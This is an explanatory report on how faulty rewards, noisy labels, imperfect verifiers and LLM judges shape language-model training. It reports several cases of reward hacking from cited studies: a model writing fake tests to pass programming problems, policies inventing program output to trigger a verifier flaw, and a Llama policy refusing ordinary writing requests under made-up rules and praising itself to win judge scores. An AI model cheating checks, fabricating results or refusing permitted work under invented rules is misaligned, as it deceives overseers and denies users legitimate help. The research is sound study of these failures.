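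OpenAI therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions rose from 0.78% to 3.12% of responses with the prompt, they might have risen from 0.01% to 0.04% without it. Both rates would have quadrupled, though most of the added mentions would still be in Nerdy responses.

This pattern is plausible because the same weights produce the responses to every prompt. Suppose training raises the logit of "goblin" by 1.39 whatever the prompt. The word's probability then roughly quadruples wherever it was small to begin with, because e^1.39 is about 4.

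When two rates grow by the same factor, the ratio between them stays the same, so most of the 78-fold gap between Nerdy and other responses would have existed before this training. The gap may have come from the prompt, which asks for playful language. This inference is rough because training samples differ from what real users ask.

OpenAI concludes that the habit probably transferred from Nerdy training to everything else. The parallel rise fits that conclusion, but it would also occur if another part of training made the words more common under all prompts. Repeating the run without the Nerdy reward would distinguish the two explanations. OpenAI reports no such run, which may be too expensive to justify for such a minor quirk.

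The closest independent experiment gives OpenAI's account qualified support. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, collected thousands of answers to ordinary questions, with the word "goblin" in every answer. They fine-tuned small open models to imitate these answers under one system prompt, then counted how often the models used the word under that prompt and under others.

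When the training prompt was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, goblin mentions were mostly confined to that prompt, where their rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than under the other prompts. Training with "You are a helpful assistant" spread the habit to other prompts. Qwen3-4B then mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under the training prompt and 39.4% under the others.

Taken alone, the first result fits poorly with OpenAI's explanation, because Nerdy training barely affected other prompts. But the effect did spread when the model had already learned the habit. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model on goblins with no system prompt, which brought the goblin rate to about 40% to 46% under all kinds of prompts. They then trained it again under one of three prompts, which raised the rate under the other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. Without the first round, the same training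 left that rate at 0.4%. If OpenAI's models already had a slight tendency to mention goblins by default, as the older chat logs suggest, rewarding goblins under the Nerdy prompt could have strengthened the habit under all prompts.

Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behavior under every prompt. They suggest that training under a prompt close to the default changes this persona, while training under a more unusual prompt has a more local effect. To measure closeness, they compared the model's average internal activity under each prompt with its activity under no system prompt. Across four behaviors and 15 training prompts, the farther a training prompt was from the default, the less the trained behavior tended to spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for a Llama model.

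These models imitated examples and never received a reward for goblins, so the experiment is not a replication. In the same work, Zhao and colleagues did use reinforcement learning in a separate test of a different behavior. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems where it could get full reward by writing its own fake test. All training used a single prompt for a Python programmer. After training, the model cheated on 50% of problems under that prompt and on 42% to 55% under three others, one of which told it not to cheat. Behavior learned from a faulty reward can apparently spread well beyond the prompt where the reward applied.

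### How the habit spread to later models

The second route is through training data. Developers often save a model's responses from reinforcement learning and use them for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example responses word for word. If some saved responses mention goblins, the next model learns to mention them too. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

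A scoring error can therefore persist after a developer deletes the reward that caused it, because the responses it favored stay in the dataset. The usual KL penalty doesn't help much either, because a starting model fine-tuned on those responses already writes about goblins. Suppose that reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of a goblin by only 2.7 in each generation, and that fine-tuning passes the new rate on in full. After three generations, the odds are about 20 times higher.

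It is unknown how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from reused responses. OpenAI does not say what share of the fine-tuning data contained creature words, or whether a model trained on the same data without those words would have lost the habit.

### Repairs

Besides retiring the personality, OpenAI removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered training data containing creature words. Both changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. For that model, OpenAI relied on the instruction in Codex. It also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who want the model to mention creatures.

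An instruction doesn't change the model's weights, so it can only suppress the habit, with varying success. In one test by Zhao and colleagues, a model trained to accept every harmful request still accepted 26% of them when its system prompt told it to refuse.

Filtering the data addresses the cause more directly, but it requires knowing which words to look for. Most corrections for length and formatting have the same limitation. A filter that only matches words would also discard sensible answers about raccoons. OpenAI doesn't say whether its filter takes context into account.

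Zhao and colleagues tested a remedy that does not require naming the habit. During training, they added a KL penalty for changes in how the model responds with no system prompt. For Qwen3-4B trained on goblins with a helpful-assistant prompt, this cut the goblin rate under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly to 61.0%. In the programming experiment, a similar penalty reduced cheating to 0.2% or less and kept most of the gain in accuracy. Such a penalty might have confined the goblins to Nerdy, but only if OpenAI had started from a model without them, because it preserves the starting model's default behavior, including any existing habits.

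Public evidence does not clearly show whether the repairs worked in later models. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research and user reports up to October 1, 2026, and found few comparable measurements for the newest releases. It mentions a September note in which OpenAI uses side-by-side examples to address stock terminology, awkward phrasing and unnecessary detail in the writing of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

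## Wrong labels in preference data and answer checking

OpenAI traced its goblins to a reward that favored one kind of wording. Scorers can also fail because some of the labels they rely on are wrong, such as when an annotator picks the worse of two responses or an answer key contains a mistake. The harm to the policy depends less on how many labels are wrong than on whether the errors follow a pattern the policy can learn.

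### Mistakes and differences of opinion

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many labels are wrong in five public datasets. It uses Cleanlab, software that flags labels conflicting with a trained model's predictions. Cleanlab flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP, which is built from votes on Reddit comments.

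These flagged mistakes are unconfirmed, and the two highest figures are probably too high. Pan and colleagues label each response individually, but the annotators of HH-RLHF only compared responses in pairs. A good answer that lost to a slightly better one may then count as bad, which could lead the software to flag it.

Some flagged labels may also reflect real differences of opinion. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to response B and the rest prefer B. Now suppose everyone prefers A but clicks the wrong button 30% of the time. Either way, A gets 70% of the votes, and a Bradley-Terry model fits the same scores. Those scores describe people's preferences correctly in the first case but understate how much better A is in the second. Asking each person twice would distinguish the two cases. People with settled opinions would repeat their answer, while careless clickers would give the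 same answer twice only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

Mistakes are easier to identify when a question has a right answer. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs plain-English questions with database queries that answer them. One researcher proposed a correction and another verified it. They corrected 372 examples (62%) and disagreed only twice.

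### What random flips do to a reward model

Suppose that a share ε of preference labels flip at random. If the true probability of preferring A to B is p, the labels favor A with probability

(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε) × p

With 20% of labels flipped, a response that is truly preferred with probability 0.90 appears in the data as preferred with probability 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.74. In a Bradley-Terry model, the score gap is the logarithm of the odds, so the fitted gap shrinks from log(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 to log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05.

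As long as ε is below one half, a true preference above 0.5 stays above 0.5, and enough data will still put A ahead of B. But the score gap between them shrinks, and large gaps shrink the most. At ε = 0.2, a true preference of 0.60 keeps about 60% of its gap, which goes from 0.41 to 0.24, while a preference of 0.99 keeps less than a third, going from 4.60 to 1.35. No fitted gap can exceed 1.39, because even a unanimous preference appears as 0.80. Since gaps shrink by different proportions, dividing all scores by one constant, as temperature scaling does, can't restore them.

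Smaller margins weaken training. Under the ideal-policy formula with β = 0.5, a margin of 2.20 multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse one by 81, while a margin of 1.05 multiplies them by only 8. A developer can partly compensate by lowering β.

Random flips also make the data less informative. When 20% of labels are flipped, finding out which response people prefer in a close pair takes about 2.8 (1/0.6²) times as many labels. If gains grow as slowly with data as Aouad and colleagues found, cutting 100,000 comparisons to the equivalent of 36,000 would lower the achievable gain by only about 5%.

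This reassuring result holds only if the label flips are random. It does not apply when annotators err mostly in one direction, for example when users approve of flattery.

### Experiments with corrupted preference labels

In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (March 2026), Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues deliberately corrupted labels in HelpSteer2, where annotators rate each comparison on seven levels from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). Their reward model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, learns cutoffs that divide score differences into these seven levels.

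In one set of runs, they replaced a share of the labels with levels drawn at random from the seven possible ones. This is milder than flipping the same share, because three of the seven levels favor the same response as the original label and one is a tie. Replacing half the labels reverses only about 21% of clear preferences. The table gives accuracy on two benchmarks, in percent.

| Labels replaced | Clear preferences reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
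|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3 | 65.4 |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4 | 65.5 |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2 | 59.7 |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2 | 45.2 |

Accuracy fell gradually as more labels were replaced, until no correct labels remained. With unlimited data it should not have fallen before that point, but this training set has fewer than 9,000 comparisons. Accuracy fell most on difficult distinctions. With half the labels replaced, it fell by 9 points on a set of hard chat questions and by 2 on safety.

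In other runs, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels one level up or down, with the direction chosen at random. Even when they did this to every label, RewardBench accuracy was 84.6%, about the same as with clean data. A one-level shift never reverses a preference. At most, it turns a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference. Although they call these errors systematic, the experiment therefore doesn't show that reward models tolerate errors that consistently lean one way, such as those of annotators who favor confident answers.

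Less accurate reward models also tend to have smaller margins, which can weaken the policy's training. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) took reward models from three points in a training run, with accuracies of 85%, 75% and 65%, and trained a policy on each. GPT-4o then compared the policies' answers to 200 questions. The policy from the 85% model beat the one from the 75% model by a net 4 points and the one from the 65% model by a net 25. The 65% model's scores also varied a third as much as the 85% model's, clustering around the middle of the scale. Lv and colleagues could not separate the effect of wrong rankings from the effect of small margins.

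### A loss that corrects for flips

If a developer knows the flip rate, the loss can account for it. A standard correction replaces the loss on each pair with

[(1 − ε) × loss(observed label) − ε × loss(opposite label)] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the ordinary loss on the true label. For example, if A scores 1 point above B, the ordinary loss is 0.31 for the label A and 1.31 for the label B. With ε = 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.02 for the label A and 1.65 for the label B. If the true label is A, the observed label is A 80% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31, which is the loss clean data would give.

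Dividing by 1 − 2ε multiplies everything by 5 at a flip rate of 0.4, including the random variation in which labels flipped. At 0.5 the correction fails because the divisor is zero. The corrected loss also has no lower limit. For a pair with a single label, widening the score gap in the direction of that label can make the loss arbitrarily negative, so a large network can keep widening the gaps on individual pairs.

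A wrong estimate of ε also causes problems. Suppose 10% of labels flip but the developer assumes 20%. A true preference of 0.90 appears as 0.82 in the labels, and the correction turns this into (0.82 − 0.2)/0.6 = 1.03. No predicted probability can reach 1.03, so the loss again favors an infinite score gap.

The most serious problem is that the error rate is rarely the same for all labels. Pan and colleagues point out that errors are more common on complex or ambiguous prompts. On some pairs, annotators may be wrong more often than right. Suppose that careful people prefer an honest answer with probability 0.70, but 60% of the labels on such pairs are flipped because a false answer sounds convincing. The honest answer then wins only 46% of the recorded comparisons. Correcting for an average flip rate of 20% lowers this to 43%, which strengthens the wrong preference.

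Pan and colleagues propose leaving out suspicious examples instead. Their method matches labels to the reward model's predictions for similar responses, and leaves the worst-fitting share unmatched. This allows the error rate to vary between examples. But if annotators make the same mistake on all similar responses, the wrong labels agree with one another, so the method is unlikely to exclude them. It could also discard correct but unusual labels.

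### How often answer checkers are wrong

Verifiers make it easier to measure what wrong labels do to a policy, because researchers can choose problems with known answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, October 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors.

Programs that compare a final answer with a reference mostly make false negative errors, such as rejecting "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". On mathematics problems, they are almost always right when they accept an answer, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Results also depend heavily on settings. Four configurations of common checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of the same set of equivalent answers.

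Tests for computer programs more often give false positives, because no test suite covers every case. For MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the solutions that a more thorough set rejected. On inspection, only about half of those solutions were wrong, so the thorough tests had wrongly rejected the rest. LLM judges also tend to accept too many answers, and some accept even empty ones.

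Reference answers can be wrong too. According to Gupta and Joshi, 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, are wrong, as are about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a large dataset of labeled steps from mathematical solutions.

### How J scales the learning signal

Two error rates can be combined into one number that predicts how fast a policy learns from a verifier with random errors:

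J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that guesses by coin flip has J = 0. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, so its J was 0.90. An LLM verifier had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, so its J was 0.50. If a verifier gives the wrong verdict with probability ε, whether or not the answer is correct, J is 1 − 2ε, the same factor as in the corrected loss.

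Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. A wrong answer then scores 0.1 on average and a right one 0.8. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so only the difference between these two averages, J = 0.7, affects training.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simplified policy that answers one question either rightly or wrongly. The share of right answers rises toward 100% if J is positive, drifts without direction if J is zero, and falls toward zero if J is negative. Random noise that leaves J positive therefore slows learning but doesn't change the end result. The paper estimates that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps.

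Their formulas also show why noise can do harm in practice. Late in training, the share of wrong answers shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if there are no false negatives, where t is the number of steps, but only in proportion to 1/t if there are some. Cutting that share by 90% takes about 3 times the total number of steps in the first case and 10 times in the second. A real training run has a fixed budget, so it may end well before the policy trained on noisy labels catches up.

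Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems with random errors in the verdicts. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Gupta and Joshi report that, with J at 0.3, the model reached 16.0% when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% when it was trained on error-free verdicts.

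The harm from false positives probably arises because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. The average advantage of right answers over wrong ones is then J/σ instead of J, where J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Suppose that 80% of a policy's answers are wrong. With 60% false negatives and 10% false positives, the verifier accepts 16% of all answers, σ is 0.37 and the difference is 0.82. With the two rates swapped, it accepts 66%, σ is 0.47 and the difference is 0.63. J is 0.3 in both cases, but on hard problems false positives weaken the training signal more than false negatives do.

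### When the policy can learn to trigger an error

J describes a verifier whose errors depend only on whether the answer is right. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested verifiers whose errors also depend on other things. The task was to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They began with a perfect verifier and added one kind of error at a time, then trained two models for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. Both models got about 20% of answers right before training. The table gives the percentage of new problems they answered correctly after training.

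| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that contain a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
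| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly slowed learning, though they reduced OLMo's score by up to 13.5 points within the 500 steps. Systematic false negatives did little harm, because the models learned to avoid whatever the verifier wrongly rejected. In an extreme version, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to reply in Chinese, while OLMo kept writing in English but added repeated words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both models then learned arithmetic.

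Systematic false positives were much worse. Within about 50 steps, the verifier that tolerated a 10% error accepted nearly all wrong answers because they fell within that margin. Every answer in a group then got the same score, so learning stopped.

The "Certainly" and "python" errors followed the same rule but had very different effects. With "Certainly", the models mostly put the word in front of an ordinary solution, which stayed fairly good. The "python" error led them to write a short program and then make up its output. In one example, the right answer was 79.637 and the model reported about −33. Training reinforced all the behavior that came with the word, including making up the result.

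Egashira and colleagues measured this association between a trigger and the quality of the answers. They take all answers containing a phrase and average the normalized scores that a perfect verifier would give them. They then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different short phrase as the trigger. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Share of answers at the start | Average normalized true score | Final share correct |
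|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

A phrase that correlated with good answers spread, and the policy's performance stayed mediocre. A common phrase that correlated with bad answers led to collapse, and when the phrase was "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions. A rare phrase that correlated with bad answers disappeared. This fits Shang and colleagues' rule that each response gains in proportion to its starting probability. About 20% of answers were right at the start, so right answers spread much faster than a phrase found in 6% of answers, and once most answers were right, the phrase brought little extra reward.

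The same reasoning may explain why an unreliable trigger is much less dangerous. When the "python" error occurred only half the time, neither model exploited it, and training went almost as well as with a perfect verifier. At that rate, a wrong answer containing the word scores 0.5 on average, while a right answer always scores 1. When the error occurred 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. Qwen's accuracy began to fall, then recovered after about 100 steps.

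None of this is visible in the verifier's error rate before training. In another comparison, the verifier accepted wrong answers on only one side of the right one, either too high or too low. It made fewer errors at the start than the verifier that accepted both, but the policies trained with it ended up worse, apparently because they learned to overestimate or underestimate. The starting model also matters. When Egashira and colleagues began with a different Qwen model, already trained to follow instructions, the "python" error had no effect because that model never wrote the word during training.

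The main results held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But these experiments used simple arithmetic and artificial errors, and real verifiers can have several overlapping faults.

### Why studies disagree about noise

Some studies conclude that a policy can learn from very poor labels. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and flipped the rewards for a random 40% of the questions, so that wrong answers to those questions earned 1 and right answers earned 0. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for clean rewards. When they flipped the rewards for 50% of the questions, which makes J zero, the model did not learn.

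One reason is that training may mostly bring out abilities the model already has, which does not require a very accurate reward. Lv and colleagues also tried a reward that counted phrases such as "First I need to" and never checked the answer. Accuracy peaked at 70.2%, then declined as the model wrote so much that it ran out of space before answering. Egashira and colleagues' experiment also supports this explanation. Making the untrained Qwen3-1.7B's choice of words less random raised its accuracy from 20.6% to 53.3%.

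Zhu and Kang reach the opposite conclusion about noise. They re-examined an earlier result in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained entirely on supposedly wrong answers, came within 5 points of clean training on MATH-500. The answers were the model's own apparent mistakes on another set of problems, but 8 of the first 20 that Zhu and Kang looked at were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognize an equivalent form. After checking all the data with GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, they removed 16.4% of it.

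A model trained on the remaining 12,769 problems, where the labels really were wrong, scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on clean labels, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on two other sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose. The average drop was 1.5 points with 10% of labels wrong and 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

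Human mistakes had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on both the original and corrected versions of the 600 BIRD examples. Training with the original labels gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than training with the corrected ones, measured on a separately corrected test set.

Gupta and Joshi explain most of this conflict by the kind of error in each study. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for randomly chosen questions, so the wrong rewards had no consistent pattern, and the 60% of questions with correct rewards outweighed them. Zhu and Kang's wrong labels each rewarded a particular wrong answer that the model was already inclined to give. The model could therefore earn rewards easily by repeating its mistakes, and its average reward during training was 149% higher than with clean labels.

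In Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards, even though J was 0.4 and the theory predicts slower learning. They attribute this to the model's weaker reasoning ability. They also expected flips of individual answers to be less harmful than flips of whole questions, but another study in the survey found the reverse. Flipping whole groups of answers at rates up to 15% lowered scores by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of individual answers lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

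Random errors can also permanently lower accuracy when training includes a KL penalty. Suppose the starting model is right 20% of the time and β is 0.2. With a perfect verifier, right answers score 1 point more than wrong ones, and the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(1/0.2) = 148, which makes it right 97% of the time. With J = 0.5, the average difference is half a point, the multiplier falls to e^(0.5/0.2) = 12, and the policy is right only 75% of the time. More training does not help, because 75% is the best trade-off between the score and the penalty. One study with a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes over the data found losses from 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Part of this may come from its unusual training settings, since restoring a standard limit on the size of updates recovered about 6 points.

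Some policies improve even when J is zero. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with completely random rewards, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about why, but some suspect that the model saw the test during its original training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Lv and colleagues' main result comes from a related Qwen model and the same test, so memorized problems may have made noise look less harmful there too. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

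### Repairs

Verifier rewards can be corrected for errors much as preference labels can. The simplest correction subtracts the false positive rate from each reward and divides the result by J. Another needs only the false negative rate, which developers can estimate during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a second verifier. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points from this second method with real verifiers. But both methods assume that errors depend only on whether the answer is right. Zhu and Kang found that the second method did not help when half the labels were the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates. Nobody has tested either method against an error that the policy can learn to trigger.

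One trained verifier judged answers far more accurately than the usual rule-based program, but using it as the reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points. Having a small model recheck the answers that a rule-based program rejects gained 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower.

Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier for some of the training steps. Using it on one step in ten was enough to make training slower instead of letting it plateau. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step, which would be expensive if the verifier were a human expert. In most of these runs, the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

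Checking the labels is slow but dependable, and it is the only remedy Gupta and Joshi found to work for wrong reference answers. They also recommend measuring a verifier's errors on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. In one study, a verifier that worked without reference answers caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one.

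## Language models trained against LLM judges

Essays, advice and most other open-ended writing have no answer key, so developers training a policy on these tasks often use an LLM judge to grade its responses. Reasoning judges, which write out their thinking before giving a verdict, tend to do better on standard tests of judging than judges that give a verdict at once. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, investigated whether training with reasoning judges also produces better policies.

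### Design of the Meta and Yale study

The study follows Gao and colleagues in using a stronger model in place of human judgment. That model, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and the smaller judges learned from its scores. Liu and colleagues avoided using a Qwen3 model to score the responses because the judges were Qwen3 models.

The judges had 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters. Those without reasoning learned to output the labeler's score directly. The reasoning judges, which went up to 8 billion parameters because they cost more to run, learned in two stages. The first was distillation, in which the judge imitates the labeler's written reasoning as well as its score. The second was GRPO with the reward

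1 − (judge's score − labeler's score)² / 81

or −1 if the judge gave no valid score. A judge that gives a 6 where the labeler gave a 9 earns 1 − 9/81 = 0.89. The second stage mostly fixed formatting problems, such as endless repetition. These affected 5% to 10% of outputs after the first stage and less than 1% after the second.

Liu and colleagues then trained three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) against the judges, using GRPO on about 117,000 new prompts for up to 1,200 steps. The reward for a response was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. For example, if a judge gives probability 0.6 to a score of 8 and 0.4 to a score of 7, the reward is 7.6. Both the training judge and the labeler scored each policy's responses to 1,000 held-out prompts at various points in training.

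### What the policies learned

Policies trained with the judges that answer immediately overoptimized in the familiar way. Most eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their training judge but a very low score from the labeler. Larger judges delayed the decline in the labeler's score and allowed a higher peak, but even the judge with 14 billion parameters did not prevent the decline, and neither did adding a KL penalty.

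With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the labeler's score kept rising too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. Judging by the scores alone, reasoning appeared to have solved the problem.

The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge learned to refuse ordinary writing requests. It justified each refusal with an invented rule that forbade what the user had asked for, then praised its own answer. Liu and colleagues read over 100 of its responses and found the same strategy throughout. In one published example, the labeler treats the invented rule as real in its reasoning and gives the refusal a 9. The researchers rewrote the labeler's instructions several times to counter this strategy, but it still worked.

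It also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model on the Arena-Hard benchmark. The Llama policy won 89.6% of the creative-writing comparisons, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5 and 92.4% for OpenAI's o3. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's other set, which consists of hard prompts.

Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compares pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. Its answers added requirements to the user's request and met those requirements themselves. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the added requirements as the user's own and mark down the other model's answer for missing them.

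Both judges that these policies misled are OpenAI models from 2025, so it is unclear how well the strategies would work on a current judge from another developer. The Qwen policies also did not reach similar scores on Arena-Hard. But having 15 times as many parameters as the Llama policy did not protect the labeler.

Simpler exploits exist too: some judges accept near-empty answers, and Gupta and Joshi report that policies have converged on writing them.

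The labeler's score rose with the distilled judges and fell with the judges that don't reason, most likely because the distilled judges had learned the labeler's way of reasoning, including its weaknesses. The labeler would then overrate the same responses they did. Liu and colleagues found further support for this when they trained reasoning judges with GRPO alone, without showing them the labeler's reasoning. Policies trained with these judges got high scores from them but low scores from the labeler, just like policies trained with judges that don't reason.

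The whole design depends on the policy not having found a way to mislead the strong model that stands in for the true reward. Once the policy has found one, the "true" reward can rise without the responses improving.

### Agreement on a fixed test set

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with the labeler on 738 responses. They used Krippendorff's alpha:

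α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For numerical scores, disagreement is the average squared difference between two scores of the same response. A value of 0.86, shown in the table as 86, means the disagreement was 14% of what randomly matched scores would produce. The last column gives the labeler's rating of the policies at the end of training.

| Judge | Agreement with labeler | Labeler's final rating |
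|---|---|---|
| 14B, answers at once | 87.82 | Low |
| 14B, answers at once, with rubrics | 89.72 | Low |
| 8B, reasons, GRPO only | 85.99 | Low |
| 4B, reasons, distillation and GRPO | 85.94 | High |
| 8B, reasons, distillation and GRPO | 89.34 | High |

The third and fourth judges had almost the same agreement but opposite results in training. The judges that the policies exploited included the one with the highest agreement, which used rubrics. Since the high ratings went to policies that had learned to mislead the labeler, none of these agreement figures predicted bad responses.

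One reason is that the test responses came from the same collection as the judges' training data. Those responses presumably included few refusals based on invented rules, because no policy had yet been rewarded for writing them.

Test accuracy can still identify very poor judges, as *RewardBench 2* did for reward models. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges with 81% accuracy or less made a policy worse, and judges with 92% or more improved it. But they also cite a checklist-based judge that was less accurate than specialized reward models on a standard benchmark and still trained better policies.

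### Answer order and self-preference

LLM judges also have known biases that appear even when no policy is being optimized against them. One is order bias, where the verdict depends on which response comes first. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) instructed nine language models to be impartial and had them compare pairs of responses in random order. All nine still somewhat favored the first response.

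The position of a response is a spurious feature, and how much harm it does depends on how the responses are ordered. Suppose a judge picks the better response 90% of the time when it comes first and 70% of the time when it comes second. If the order is random, the judge is right 80% of the time, and its mistakes affect training much like random flips of 20% of the labels. The policy can't learn to exploit this bias because it can't choose where its response appears. But if one model's responses always come first, the bias systematically favors that model.

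The usual remedy for order bias is to judge each pair in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as a tie, which doubles the number of judgments. Another is to train the judge to ignore order. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained judges on examples that vary the order, length and formatting of answers while keeping their meaning. The 8-billion-parameter version agreed with human verdicts 76.8% of the time, compared with 69.6% for the model it started from. Without the training stage aimed at these biases, agreement was still 75.7%, so most of the gain came from the other stages. Overall agreement also measures order bias only indirectly, since a judge can become more accurate while remaining just as sensitive to order.

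Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own writing, is harder to measure because a strong model's answers may be better, in which case preferring them is correct. A fair test needs an independent measure of quality.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research projects. None of the models met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. If one of these models acted as a judge and chose its own output over an employee's better work, quality could not explain the choice. But the model might be reacting to a general feature of AI writing rather than to its own style.

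Greater capability doesn't seem to remove self-preference bias. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more advanced models were no less prone to it and sometimes more prone.

Self-preference may be worse for training than order bias, because a policy can change its style. If a judge scores text higher when it resembles the judge's own, the policy can raise its score by imitating the judge, even if its answers don't improve. Fein and colleagues found a related bias in reward models, which gave somewhat higher scores to text typical of one Qwen model.

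### Errors that judges share

Developers sometimes use a panel of judges, hoping that the judges' mistakes will cancel out. Kohli tested this with nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as correct.

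If k judges make errors with an average pairwise correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. This is the earlier formula for averaging reward models, expressed as a number of votes. However many judges with this correlation a developer adds, the total can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

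The panel's majority verdict was correct 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was correct 71.8% of the time. In a simulation where the judges had the same individual error rates but voted independently, the majority was correct about 94% of the time. On a set of preference pairs from RewardBench, the best judge was correct 95.5% of the time and the panel 92.7%. Comparing a panel with its best judge is a little unfair to the panel, since a developer needs to know the right answers to find out which judge is best.

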